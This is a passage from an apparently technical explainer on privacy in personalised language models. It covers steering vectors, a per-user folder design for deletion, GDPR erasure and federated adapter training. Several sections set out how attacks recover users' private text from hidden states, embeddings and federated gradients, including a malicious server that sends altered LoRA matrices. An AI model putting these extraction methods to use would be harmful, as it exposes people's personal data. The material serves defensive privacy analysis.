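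This design needs very little personal data. The vectors come from invented examples, so the user state can be one number for each preference. A thief might learn that Ines prefers cheap gifts, but not what she has written. However, someone has to choose the preferences in advance, and no preset preference will capture how she writes to her neurologist.

### What steering does badly

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) tested steering for 36 writing preferences on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Bullet points, formal tone and informal tone were among the easiest to steer, while rhyme, screenplay format and if-then sentences were among the hardest. Steering generally worked better for preferences that affect the whole text than for those that matter only in certain places, such as the end of a line.

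This suggests that steering should work better for Ines's short sentences than for a fact about her medication, which matters in only one sentence of one letter. Adding the same vector at every token is a poor way to supply a dose or a date, whereas retrieval can put the exact words in the prompt.

Vectors also worked less reliably outside the setting that produced them. Subbiah and colleagues made theirs from answers to short general questions, and the model expressed many preferences more weakly when it wrote summaries or emails. Combining two vectors lowered the average score for expressing each preference by 16 to 40 points out of 100, and by at least 20 points when the text stayed coherent. With four vectors, most methods produced text that expressed the preferences weakly or not at all.

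The steering strength needs careful tuning. For each preference and model, one study tried several strengths at two layers, then refined the best one in steps of 0.1. A provider could do this once for a formal-tone slider, but repeating it for millions of personal vectors would make the method less appealing.

Steering also requires access to the model's activations, so Bo and colleagues could not test closed models. The provider can steer its own model, but an outside developer needs either open weights or an interface that accepts vectors.

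### Who computes the vector

Someone has to run Ines's year of letters through the model to compute her 8 KB vector, though the vector itself seems far less sensitive than the letters. If the provider does this, it can read her whole history, as it can with retrieval or an ordinary adapter. It also needs the history again when it changes the model, because a vector made for one model's activations does not fit another's.

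Writing the neutral texts can involve a second company. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which in Ines's case would reveal the subjects of her emails to OpenAI, though not the emails themselves. If the model's weights are open and her computer is powerful enough, she can do all the work locally and keep her history there.

Fints and FleetPilot also use records from other people for the contrast, so each vector in Ines's store depends partly on a stranger's history. A provider could avoid this by using invented records instead.

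### What a stolen vector reveals

At 16 bits per number, a vector of 4,096 numbers can hold 8,192 characters of plain text, so its size alone does not protect her. Averaging offers some protection, because many different sets of letters could produce the same mean, but it protects recurring traits less well. In the three-number example, a thief who knew which direction stood for medical vocabulary could read the 1 in (3, −2, 1). In a real model, the thief could estimate that direction by comparing hidden states for texts with and without medical content.

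Hidden states can reveal much more than a trait. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues reconstructed the exact input text from a model's activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies a similar attack that uses one hidden state for every token. Someone who stole a style vector would have only one averaged difference between activations, so these results do not show that the thief could recover the text of a letter. *Activation Oracles* (2025) may be more relevant. It describes models trained to answer plain-language questions about activation vectors, including differences between them, so a thief could ask one whether the writer has an illness.

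The closest test of leakage used steering vectors for general behaviour. In *Differentially Private Steering for Large Language Model Alignment*, Goel, Hu and colleagues (2025) put one of two invented names in the examples used to build a vector, then tried to identify the name from 100 answers sampled from the steered model. With Llama-2-7B, the attack wrongly reported a name as present in 4% of cases and missed it in 1.8%. A steering vector can therefore leak a specific word from its source examples, even though it is a poor way to store facts deliberately.

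Adding noise for differential privacy raised these error rates to 10% and 19%, with little loss of quality. The same defence would work badly for one person's vector. Goel and colleagues limit each difference to a length of 1 and add noise to every number with standard deviation

σ = 2√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (nε)

where n is the number of examples. With n = 1,000, ε = 0.4 and δ = 1/(5n), σ is about 0.02. With 50 letters from Ines it would be about 0.34. Across 4,096 numbers, the noise would have a length of roughly 22, while her actual vector could be no longer than 1. Even then, as with adapters, the guarantee would cover only one letter at a time.

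No published study appears to have tested the claim that a style vector made from someone's history keeps that history private by checking whether an attacker can infer personal attributes or recover text from the vector.

Fints and FleetPilot probably reveal more than a single average would, because they keep separate vectors for each past request. Their search keys are also a risk. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* reports that an attack recovered 47.4% of short health-related instructions exactly from embeddings made by an OpenAI model. FleetPilot uses a different embedding model and longer texts, so its rate could be quite different. FleetPilot also needs the history itself as text for the prompt, so a thief who took everything it needs could read the letters directly. Its storage figure of less than 1 MB per person is incomplete because it leaves out this text.

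A plain style vector does make it easy to remove one record. If d is the difference for that record, the new average is

s′ = (ns − d) / (n − 1)

Removing the letter to the neurologist from the three-number example gives 2(3, −2, 1) − (4, −3, 2) = (2, −1, 0), which has no medical component. This is exactly the vector the system would have made without the letter. Subtracting a person's adjustments from trained weights, by contrast, does not undo their influence. The provider also has to delete old copies of the vector, because a thief who knew n and had the versions from before and after the deletion could calculate d.

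## Deleting a user: a design that combines adapters and steering

Removing one letter from Ines's style vector takes a single subtraction, but removing Ines from the system is harder if the assistant keeps several kinds of user state in different places. In April 2026, Schneider and colleagues at Microsoft AI presented the Separable Expert Architecture (SEA) to address this problem. SEA combines a personal adapter with steering vectors and keeps everything that personalises the model for one person in one folder. The provider can remove that person from the running system by deleting the folder.

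### What users share and what each folder holds

All users share a frozen base model and four LoRA adapters of rank 32, which the researchers call experts. There is one each for computer security, programming, database queries and general requests. Their training data included programming instructions and synthetic database questions, but nothing from the system's users.

Each user's folder takes up 2 to 5 MB and contains three things:

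- The routing bias is a list of four numbers that record how strongly the person leans towards each expert's subject.
- Steering vectors for layers 12, 16 and 20 adjust style, such as length and formality.
- A personal adapter of rank 4 learns from pairs of answers, one of which the person prefers. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other one, and changes only the rank-4 matrices.

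The adapter accounts for nearly all of the folder's size. In Llama-3.1-8B, three steering vectors, each with 4,096 numbers, take up only about 25 KB at 16 bits per number.

### One request in five stages

Suppose Ines attaches a spreadsheet of her seizures and asks how many she had each month.

1. **Route.** A small classifier estimates how relevant each expert is. It gives security 0.05, programming 0.15, databases 0.50 and general requests 0.30.
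2. **Bias.** The software adjusts these weights using the four numbers in her folder.
3. **Merge.** It combines the experts, in the adjusted proportions, with her personal adapter and applies the result to the base model.
4. **Steer.** It adds her steering vectors to the activations at the three chosen layers.
5. **Generate.** The model writes the answer as usual.

If rᵢ is the classifier's weight for expert i and bᵢ is the matching number in Ines's routing bias, the second stage computes

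uᵢ = rᵢ + λbᵢ and wᵢ = max(uᵢ, 0) / Σⱼ max(uⱼ, 0)

The constant λ limits the influence of her habits, and Schneider and colleagues set it to 0.5. The second formula replaces negative values with zero and rescales the rest so they add up to 1. If no value is positive, every expert gets the same weight.

Ines mostly asks general questions, so her routing bias might be (−0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.6). Halving these numbers and adding them to the classifier's weights gives (−0.05, 0.10, 0.55, 0.60). Setting the negative weight to zero and dividing the others by their sum, 1.25, gives final weights of 0, 0.08, 0.44 and 0.48. The general expert now has slightly more influence than the database expert, although this request is about a table. A routing bias can therefore make an answer worse when a user's request is unusual for them.

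### The deletion test

To delete a user, the software first tests the model without loading the user's folder, using general prompts unrelated to that person. It compares the answers with stored answers from the base model and experts alone. It then overwrites the folder with zeros, deletes it, and logs the time and the test result.

The comparison uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The software counts how often each token occurs in the two sets of answers. If p(t) and q(t) are the frequencies of token t in the new and stored answers, the divergence is

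D(p‖q) = Σₜ p(t) ln(p(t) / q(t))

The divergence is zero when the token frequencies are identical, and its unit is the nat when the natural logarithm is used. If a language had only two tokens, and each made up 50% of the new answers but they made up 80% and 20% of the stored ones, the divergence would be 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.22 nats. The measure ignores word order, so two texts with opposite meanings can have a divergence of zero.

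Two sets of answers from the same model also differ, because the software picks tokens at random. Schneider and colleagues estimated this noise at about 0.15 nats by comparing unpersonalised answers with each other. A test passes if the divergence is no more than twice the noise, or roughly 0.30 nats. The pass threshold also had a fixed minimum of 0.15 nats, which was never needed.

### Results with four invented users

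The researchers tested the design on Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B. They invented four users (a security expert, a casual programmer, a data analyst and a general user) and wrote 20 prompts, five for each expert's subject. Repeated runs produced 476 deletion tests for Phi and 490 for Llama.

The average divergence was 0.217 nats for Phi and 0.212 for Llama. At the chosen threshold, 82% of the Phi tests and 89% of the Llama tests passed. These rates depend heavily on the threshold:

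| Threshold, as a multiple of the noise | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.9% | 16.7% |
| 1.5 | 51.3% | 60.0% |
| 2 (chosen) | 81.9% | 89.2% |
| 2.5 | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| 3 | 97.1% | 99.4% |

The table doesn't support Schneider and colleagues' description of the passes and failures as two distinct groups with no ambiguous cases in between. About 61% of Phi's failures and 85% of Llama's would have passed at 2.5 times the noise, so most were only just over the threshold. The results look more like one continuous spread, which is still compatible with their explanation that the failures come from random variation in the answers.

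They also measured whether one user's folder affected another user's answers. Their contamination score measures how similar users' answers are beyond what the shared parts explain, and it was 0.009 for Phi and 0.049 for Llama. But each invented user had a different specialism, which the researchers acknowledge is the easiest case. Two security experts with different writing styles would have been a harder test.

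The evidence that the folders personalise the answers is modest. Personalised and unpersonalised answers had a word overlap of 0.236 for Phi and 0.316 for Llama, where 1 means identical sets of words. But two unpersonalised answers to the same prompt would also differ. The style score counts words from each user's keyword list, and averaged 1.71 per answer for Phi and 0.63 for Llama. An answer about computer security is likely to contain a security expert's keywords with or without a folder, and Schneider and colleagues accept that a keyword can appear without matching the person's style. They also did not test the routing bias, steering vectors and adapter separately, so it is unclear which of them makes a difference.

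### Why the test does not measure leakage

The KL comparison checks new answers against stored ones, and both sets come from the base model and experts with no folder loaded. A pass therefore confirms that the software can run without the person's folder. It cannot show whether some of Ines's data remains in the shared weights, because the same weights produced both sets of answers and any trace of her data would affect both.

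The experiment also doesn't check whether the test can detect a loaded folder. Schneider and colleagues report no KL divergence for answers generated with the folder loaded. If those answers also differed from the stored ones by about 0.21 nats, the test would pass just as often when the software had failed to remove the folder. Running the same prompts with the folder loaded would be an easy way to settle this.

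They reply that the guarantee comes from the structure of the system, and they call the KL test a sanity check. User data never trains the shared parts, so there is none to remove from them. For the prototype, this argument is sound and is stronger evidence than any pass rate. But it depends on the provider following the design in practice. Comparing answers cannot establish that, so an auditor would need to inspect the training data and check that no process copies information out of the folders.

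Theft of a user's folder remains a problem, as it is for any user state stored separately from the shared weights. Schneider and colleagues have not tested whether a stolen folder would also work with a different base model.

### Copies outside the folder

The structural guarantee covers only the system that generates answers. Deleting Ines's folder does not delete the letters and ratings the provider used to make it. The provider may want to keep this data to make a new adapter for the next base model.

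To delete Ines completely, the provider would also have to find:

- her raw history and the pairs of answers used to train her adapter
- summaries, notes and embeddings made from that history
- logs of her prompts and the assistant's answers
- copies of the folder in memory, on other servers and in backups
- any of her conversations waiting in a training set for a future model

The deletion log needs care too, since a detailed record of why and when she left would be another piece of personal data.

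Deleting data from backups is a problem well beyond AI. In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national privacy regulators, published the results of a survey of 764 organisations. Its *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) reports that half of the regulators that responded had concerns about how organisations delete data from backups. Some organisations waited for a newer backup to overwrite the old one. The EDPB accepts that changing a backup is not always advisable, but says organisations should then keep track of deletion requests and reapply them after restoring a system. Otherwise, restoring a backup after a ransomware attack could bring Ines's folder back.

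Regulators also found organisations that claimed to anonymise data instead of deleting it, but had only masked part of it or replaced names with codes. Renaming Ines's folder to a random number would have the same weakness, because the adapter inside would be unchanged.

### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) lists six grounds for using it. Ines could rely on one of them if she withdrew her consent to the processing and the provider had no other legal ground for it, or if the provider no longer needed her data for its original purpose. The provider would then have to erase the data "without undue delay", though the board acknowledges that this phrase needs further explanation for backups. Fines for violating people's rights can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's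 worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The right has five exceptions, which cover freedom of expression, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, archiving and research in some circumstances, and legal claims. None of them covers the high cost of retraining a model.

The law is fairly easy to apply to SEA's folders. A folder that the provider made from Ines's data and uses to treat her differently from other users is her personal data, even though most of it is a list of numbers. It is harder to tell whether the right also covers shared weights that her messages helped to train. That depends on whether the weights contain personal data.

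### When a model contains personal data

Ireland's regulator put this question to the board in 2024. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the view that a trained model is always anonymous, and tells regulators to assess each model separately. For a model to count as anonymous, two things must both be very unlikely:

- someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model
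- someone obtains such data by sending the model prompts, whether or not they intend to

Under the opinion, this likelihood should be "insignificant" for every person in the training data. Regulators should consider all the means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and the answer may differ between a public model and one that only a company's employees can use. The research cited in the opinion includes the extraction attacks on GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

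Some models cannot qualify as anonymous. The EDPB's opinion gives the example of a model tuned on recordings of one person's voice to imitate it. By the same reasoning, an adapter trained to write like Ines would almost certainly be personal data, though the opinion does not discuss personal adapters.

Testing alone cannot show that shared weights contain no personal data. Passing a test against known attacks is evidence only that the model resists those attacks, and regulators should also look at how the developer chose its data and trained the model. SEA's structure is therefore more valuable legally than its KL results, because a provider that can document that no user data entered the shared parts has a much simpler case to make about its users. It would still have to assess any personal data in the material that trained the base model and experts.

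Developers and civil society groups disagree about what should happen when shared weights contain personal data. *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, from the UK's privacy regulator, the ICO, summarises responses in which developers argued that retraining a model to erase someone would be impractical or technically infeasible. They preferred filters that stop the application from showing the data. Civil society groups replied that a model is unlawful if its developer cannot uphold people's rights. A filter is a weak substitute for erasure because it leaves the weights unchanged. The EDPB similarly notes that measures applied to a model's output may lower the risk from prompts without affecting extraction by someone who has the model itself.

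### Rulings and guidance since 2024

In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, published as a draft for consultation in July 2026, apply this ruling. If Ines's folder is labelled only with a random number, it remains personal data for a provider that can match the number to her account. A company that stores the folder on the provider's behalf must also treat it as personal data. Its status for a thief would depend on whether the thief could realistically work out whose folder it was, and the draft lists cybercriminals among the people whose ability to identify someone may matter.

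Under the draft, organisations also should not call data "de-identified" if people can still be identified from it. OpenAI used that word in the Navier–Stokes dispute, but outsiders cannot check whether its data meets this standard.

Captain Compliance's *EDPB Draft Guidelines on Anonymization and AI Web Scraping Spotlight Re-Identification Risks* (2026) reported that EU institutions were negotiating the Digital Omnibus, a package of reforms that could alter core concepts of the GDPR. A court case about Google's Gemini is less likely to settle how privacy law treats model weights. An adviser to the Court of Justice discussed the trained model itself in November 2026 (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*), but the case concerns copyright, and the adviser considered the questions about training hypothetical.

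The draft guidelines contain a more useful comparison than SEA's deletion test. An organisation can produce a result with and without a person's records to see whether a conclusion about them depends on their data. The result relates to that person if the conclusion follows only from the version with their records, and comes from general patterns if it follows equally from both. For a model, this would mean training it twice, with and without Ines's messages, as in the strongest membership inference attacks, and checking whether only the version trained on her messages reveals her epilepsy.

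SEA would need a comparison of this kind if its shared experts were updated from users' interactions, an improvement Schneider and colleagues suggest making with differential privacy. The experts would then contain a small, bounded influence from many users, so deleting a user's folder would no longer remove every trace of their data. The researchers have not yet tested how much privacy this would provide or how much it would reduce quality.

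## Federated training: sending updates instead of data

SEA's guarantee holds only while user data stays out of the shared parts. Federated learning lets a provider keep improving those parts from what people do without collecting their data. Each device trains a copy of the shared model on its owner's data and sends back only the resulting changes to the weights. Ines's letters would stay on her phone, but the phone would send the server weight changes computed from them. The server combines everyone's changes into weights that all users share, so the shared model is still trained on user data even though that data isn't stored centrally.

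### One round of training

A round of federated training has four steps:

1. The server picks a group of devices and sends them the current shared weights.
2. Each device trains the model on its own data, usually for several steps.
3. Each device sends back its new weights, or the difference from the old ones. This difference is its update.
4. The server averages the results, and the average becomes the shared model for the next round.

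The standard method is federated averaging (FedAvg). In the form given by Wang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Context-Aware Personalized Recommendation*, people with more data count for more:

wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ

Here wₖ is the set of weights from user k's device, nₖ is the number of training examples on that device, and n is the total number of examples across the group.

Suppose one number in the shared model is 1.00 at the start of a round, and Ines trains it along with two other users:

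| User | Training examples | Value after local training | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 100 | 1.30 | 10% |
| Omar | 300 | 0.90 | 30% |
| Lena | 600 | 1.10 | 60% |

The new shared value is 0.1 × 1.30 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 1.10 = 1.06. Without Ines it would have been about 1.03, so her letters have changed a number in everyone's model by almost 0.03. If she deletes the letters the next day, the number stays at 1.06 and the next round starts from there. Removing her influence is as hard as it is after ordinary training.

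In a simpler method, FedSGD, each device computes one gradient over all its data and sends it. With FedAvg, a device that makes E passes over N examples in batches of B takes EN/B steps (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024, *SoK*, a review of attacks on federated learning). If Ines's phone makes three passes over 100 examples in batches of ten, it takes 30 steps, and the server receives only their combined effect, which makes it harder to reconstruct her letters.

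### Averaging adapters

Sending a whole language model back and forth every round is impractical, so federated systems for language models often freeze the model and train only adapters.

Averaging adapters introduces a small mathematical problem, because the average of several products BA generally differs from the product of the averages. Suppose each matrix held a single number. If Ines has B = 1 and A = 2, and Omar has B = 3 and A = 4, their changes BA are 2 and 12, which average 7. Averaging B and A separately gives 2 and 3, whose product is 6.

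*RBLA+* (2026) lists several ways to avoid this problem. FFA-LoRA gives every device the same frozen A and trains only B, so the average is exact and each device has less to send. FedSA-LoRA trains both matrices but shares only one of them. Other methods correct the average afterwards or train the two matrices alternately.

### A shared adapter and a private one

A single shared adapter does not personalise anything, because every user gets the same one. Personalised designs add a second adapter that stays on the device. For user i, a layer then computes

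W₀x + B_g A_g x + BᵢAᵢx

Federated averaging combines users' updates to the global pair, B_g and A_g, while the local pair, Bᵢ and Aᵢ, trains only on that person's data. Ideally, the local adapter would learn Ines's habit of writing short sentences, and the global one would learn the usual layout of an insurance complaint. But the formula doesn't enforce this division. Both adapters train on her letters, so her drug names can affect the global one too.

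*SDFLoRA* (2026) describes a system that splits each person's adapter into a shared module and a private module. The server averages only the shared modules, and only these need noise for privacy. Adding noise to the private module would make it worse without hiding anything from the server, because that module never leaves the phone.

The shared and private parts may also need different kinds of adapter. *FedLAFP* (2026) compares LoRA with RandLoRA, which can make full-rank changes, on a simple, artificial linear problem with known shared and private components. LoRA gave more accurate averages, while RandLoRA captured individual differences better. Because the problem was so simple, the result is only weak evidence about how to learn someone's writing style.

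Jiang and Sarkar (2026), in *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, instead have the server average the base model itself each round, while every device keeps a private adapter trained on its owner's preferences between pairs of answers. Their method consistently reached a lower gradient norm than fully shared training, a sign that training had settled better, but it was only competitive at predicting which answers each client preferred.

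### Personalised, local and fully shared training compared

*FedALT* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison. It gave each of eight clients one language task, such as reading comprehension or sentiment analysis, and tested each on that task. The table shows the average scores.

| Design | What clients share | Llama-2-7B | Bloom-560M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local only | Nothing | 62.86 | 44.40 |
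| FedIT | One adapter for everyone | 62.19 | 44.33 |
| FFA-LoRA | One adapter with A frozen | 56.78 | 40.44 |
| FedSA-LoRA | One of the two matrices | 63.47 | 46.98 |
| FedDPA | A global adapter, alongside a local one | 64.64 | 46.99 |
| FDLoRA | A global adapter, alongside a local one | 65.17 | 45.54 |
| FedALT | The average of other clients' adapters | 67.55 | 48.09 |

Fully shared training did slightly worse than no sharing. With Llama-2, FedIT helped on four tasks and hurt on the other four. Its largest loss was on turning structured data into text, where it scored 49.23 against 55.14 for local training. No federated method beat local training on that task. FFA-LoRA's exact averaging did not help it here either, and it came last with both models.

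FedALT keeps other people's influence separate. Each client continues training its own adapter from where it left off, alongside a frozen "rest-of-world" adapter that averages everyone else's. A small network, the mixer, sets how much each adapter contributes for each input. This worked better than fixed proportions in the paper's tests.

These results don't show how much Ines would gain. Her letters and Omar's differ in style and subject, but they are more alike than sentiment analysis and reading comprehension, so averaging might do less damage. But each client had a whole task dataset, and a person with a short history would have much less to train on. Bian and colleagues also tried up to 24 clients with the smaller model, and FedALT stayed ahead, though a keyboard or assistant would have millions of users.

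FedALT's "individual" adapter is also less private than its name suggests, because every client uploads it to the server after each round and only the mixer stays local. The provider could therefore run the same membership inference attacks as a thief who had stolen the adapter. Bian and colleagues mention an alternative in which the server sends everyone the overall average and each client subtracts its own contribution. The server would then need only the sum of the adapters, which it could compute cryptographically without seeing the individual ones. With just two clients, though, each could recover the other's exact adapter by subtraction.

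### Recovering text from a gradient

Gradient inversion reconstructs training data from the gradient or update that a device sends. Unlike membership inference, it doesn't require the attacker to have a candidate text.

*DAGER* (2024) introduced the first attack to recover whole batches of text exactly. It uses the way a layer's gradient depends on its input. If Z is a matrix with one row for each token's vector, and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradient for the weights W is

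∂L/∂W = ZᵀG

Every column of this matrix is a weighted sum of the token vectors. If the batch has fewer tokens than there are numbers in each vector, the columns cover only a small part of the space. The vectors of the tokens in the batch lie in that part, and those of other tokens almost never do.

Suppose a model uses three-number vectors and Ines's text consists of "seizure", (1, 0, 1), and "diary", (0, 1, 1). In any weighted sum of these vectors, the third number equals the first plus the second. The server knows the model's vocabulary and can test every word for this pattern. "Soup", with the vector (1, 1, 0), fails because 1 + 1 is not 0. The attack then uses the gradient of the next layer to put the tokens in order. In a model like GPT-2 or Llama-2, that layer's vector for a token depends on the tokens before it, so the attacker can build each text one token at a time.

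This recovered batches of up to 128 texts almost perfectly. The server only analysed the gradients it received and did not have to interfere with training. The main condition is that the total number of tokens stays below the length of the vectors, which is 4,096 for Llama-2-7B, enough for a few of Ines's letters.

### Conditions for attacking adapters

LoRA makes this attack harder. The gradient for the matrix A has only r rows, where r is the adapter's rank, so it can cover at most r directions. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) points out that DAGER therefore needs the text to have no more than r tokens. At rank 8, almost no complete sentence is short enough. At the start of training, the adapter's other matrix, B, is zero, so the gradient for A, which contains B as a factor, is also zero.

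Other attacks get around this limit. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a different kind of adapter, placed directly after the layer that turns tokens into vectors. The researchers used this adapter's gradient to work out which words the text contained, then assembled sentences using grammar, context and the gradients of later adapters. They recovered batches of up to 128 texts with ROUGE scores above 99 out of 100, again with a server that followed the rules. They say the attack would not directly apply to other types of small trainable module, so the result doesn't show that ordinary LoRA leaks this much.

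Sami and colleagues attacked ordinary LoRA, but their attack relies on a malicious server. The server sends the victim's phone an altered model that passes token vectors through its layers almost unchanged. It also sets the LoRA matrices so that each column of B's gradient reveals the token at one chosen position. A rank-4 adapter exposes four tokens per layer, or 16 across four layers. With 16-token texts and RoBERTa-base, a small language model, recovery was nearly perfect. It fell to between 42% and 52% of tokens when the phone trained on 64 texts at once, and longer texts also reduced it.

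The altered model is useless for its normal job, so Ines might notice the attack. But phones often train overnight while charging, and the attack needs only one round of training, so the server would already have her text by the time she noticed.

### How likely the attacks are to work in practice

In 2024, Du and colleagues concluded that gradient inversion posed a limited threat to real federated systems. They found that attacks became much harder as devices took more local steps, worked mainly early in training, and often failed after simple processing such as rounding the gradients. They also considered attacks by a cheating server unrealistic because clients could detect them. Most of the attacks they reviewed were on images.

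Later work weakens parts of this conclusion. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) replaced DAGER's yes-or-no test for each token with a gradual search for vectors close to the right subspace, which tolerates rounding and noise. They attacked full gradients, not LoRA updates, from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, using 16-token passages. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores out of 100 after they added random noise to every number in the gradient.

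| Passages in the batch | No noise | Noise of 0.0001 | Noise of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

The original DAGER attack recovered nothing at either noise level. In a separate test, noise barely affected the trained model's accuracy until the level exceeded 0.01, so a developer could add even the highest level in this table with little effect on accuracy. That level would give reasonable protection to a batch of eight passages but little to a single passage.

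In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128. The server only observed the training, and the attack used one gradient from a single step.

Du and colleagues' point about local steps holds up better. The strongest results for passive attacks mostly come from single gradients, while Ines's phone might take 30 steps before sending anything. *DAGER* also tests its attack on FedAvg, so extra steps don't guarantee privacy. Her risk is highest if the phone trains on one short message, takes one step and sends the update to a server that can see it separately from other users' updates.

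### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing individual updates. The server needs only their sum, so the devices mask their updates with random values that cancel out when the server adds the updates together.

In the three-user example, Ines changed the value by +0.30, Omar by −0.10 and Lena by +0.10. Multiplied by their numbers of examples, their contributions are 30, −30 and 60. Each pair of users agrees on a secret number, which one adds and the other subtracts:

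- Ines and Omar agree on 400. Ines adds it and Omar subtracts it.
- Lena and Ines agree on 150. Lena adds it and Ines subtracts it.
- Omar and Lena agree on 220. Omar adds it and Lena subtracts it.

| User | Contribution | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 30 | 30 + 400 − 150 = 280 |
| Omar | −30 | −30 − 400 + 220 = −210 |
| Lena | 60 | 60 + 150 − 220 = −10 |
| Sum | 60 | 60 |

Dividing 60 by the 1,000 examples gives a change of 0.06, so the new value is 1.06, as before. The server cannot infer anything useful about Ines from the figure 280. Real protocols use much larger random numbers and can recover when a phone drops out halfway through a round.

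The sum can still leak information, though the risk is much lower with thousands of users than with three. If Omar and Lena both give the server their contributions, it can subtract them from the sum to get Ines's. When each device sends one gradient, the sum also closely resembles the gradient of one large batch. An attack like DAGER's can therefore recover text from it if everyone's tokens together stay under the limit, though the server would not learn who wrote what. *SOMP* (2026) presents an attack designed for combined gradients, which improves most on earlier methods for long texts and larger batches.

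A cheating server can avoid the problem of large groups. Sami and colleagues sent the altered LoRA matrices to their targets and matrices full of zeros to everyone else. Each matrix's gradient contains the other matrix as a factor, so when both are zero, the users who received them contribute nothing to the sum. With up to 100 users in the group, the attack recovered every token of the targets' 16-token texts and about 80% of 32-token texts.

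Secure aggregation therefore works only if the phones can check that they have all received the same, unaltered model. Attestation can help by giving them evidence of which software the server is running. Even with an honest server, secure aggregation does not protect against other users, who can query the finished model and try to extract training data from it.

### Clipping and noise

Differential privacy addresses what the sum and the finished model can reveal. In each round, the system first limits the length of every user's update Δₖ to a fixed value C:

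Δₖ′ = Δₖ × min(1, C / ‖Δₖ‖)

With C = 1, an update of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size, while an update of length 0.5 stays the same. The system then adds random noise to the sum and divides by the number of users K:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (Σₖ Δₖ′ + noise) / K

The noise in each weight has a standard deviation of σC. No user can change the sum by more than C, so the noise can hide whether any one user took part. For the same σ, the noise in the average shrinks in proportion to the number of users, so it is 100 times smaller with 10,000 users than with 100.

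If the server adds the noise, Ines has to trust it to do so. Alternatively, each phone can add a small share of the noise before masking its update, so the server only sees a noisy sum.

The (ε, δ) guarantee is the same as for retrieval, but it applies to the whole training process. Changing one person's data can raise the probability of any set of resulting models to at most e^ε times its original value, plus δ.

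Suppose δ is close to zero and someone thinks there is a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, that Ines's data helped train the model. Seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. At ε = 1 they rise to at most 2.718 to 1, which is a probability of 2.718 / 3.718, or 73%. If the starting estimate was 1%, it can rise to about 2.7%.

The protection weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 8, a 50% suspicion could in theory rise to 99.97%. The calculation must include every round Ines takes part in, because each one reveals a little more.

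Differential privacy also doesn't prevent people from learning general facts that apply to Ines. If the model learns from thousands of users that a certain drug treats epilepsy, anyone who sees her mention the drug can infer that she has epilepsy.

### Protecting a record or a person

A differential privacy guarantee can cover one record or everything one person contributed. If 50 of Ines's letters mention her epilepsy, record-level protection at ε = 1 gives a standard bound of ε = 50 for all of them together, which offers no practical protection.

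User-level protection treats all of Ines's data as one unit. It suits federated learning because the system can clip her phone's whole update. If the system clips the gradient for each letter separately, the guarantee covers only single letters. When a company publishes a value for ε, Ines needs to know whether it applies to all her data or to single letters. If the system counts devices as users, her phone and tablet get separate guarantees.

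### What differential privacy costs in accuracy

Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off for LoRA in *Leaky Students*, using a non-federated experiment. A small "student" model learned from a larger "teacher" that could see the reference answers. They trained the student in three ways and ran a membership inference attack that compared it with eight reference models. The differentially private version, DP-LoRA, had record-level protection at ε ≈ 8.

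The table shows the improvement over the original student in percentage points, followed by the attack's AUC, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Subject | Full training | LoRA | DP-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +5.00, AUC 0.916 | +2.50, AUC 0.646 | +1.67, AUC 0.490 |
| Medical questions | +3.98, AUC 0.967 | +2.46, AUC 0.787 | +0.04, AUC 0.504 |
| Programming | +0.57, AUC 0.847 | +0.14, AUC 0.659 | +0.07, AUC 0.510 |

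LoRA alone reduced the leakage but left a clear signal. With DP-LoRA, the attack did no better than chance, although the formal guarantee at ε = 8 is weak. Koga and colleagues saw the same pattern with retrieval at ε = 10. Real attacks often achieve much less than the formal bound allows, but a future attack may come closer.

Performance dropped most on medical questions, where DP-LoRA lost almost all the benefit of training. The mathematics result is weaker than it looks, because the test had only 30 problems with eight attempts each, and the gap between LoRA and DP-LoRA is two correct answers out of 240. LoRA improved programming only slightly, so DP-LoRA had little improvement to lose there.

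Chen and colleagues, who attacked federated adapters, also found that differential privacy defended better than deleting small values from the gradients. But it harmed the model so much that they considered it unsuitable for real use.

These findings are discouraging for a service with a modest number of users. User-level protection would generally need more noise than the record-level protection Lu and colleagues tested, and that noise averages out only across many users.

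### Phone keyboards

Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android, uses federated learning to train the models that suggest the next word. These models have only a few million weights, so a phone can train one quickly and send a small update.

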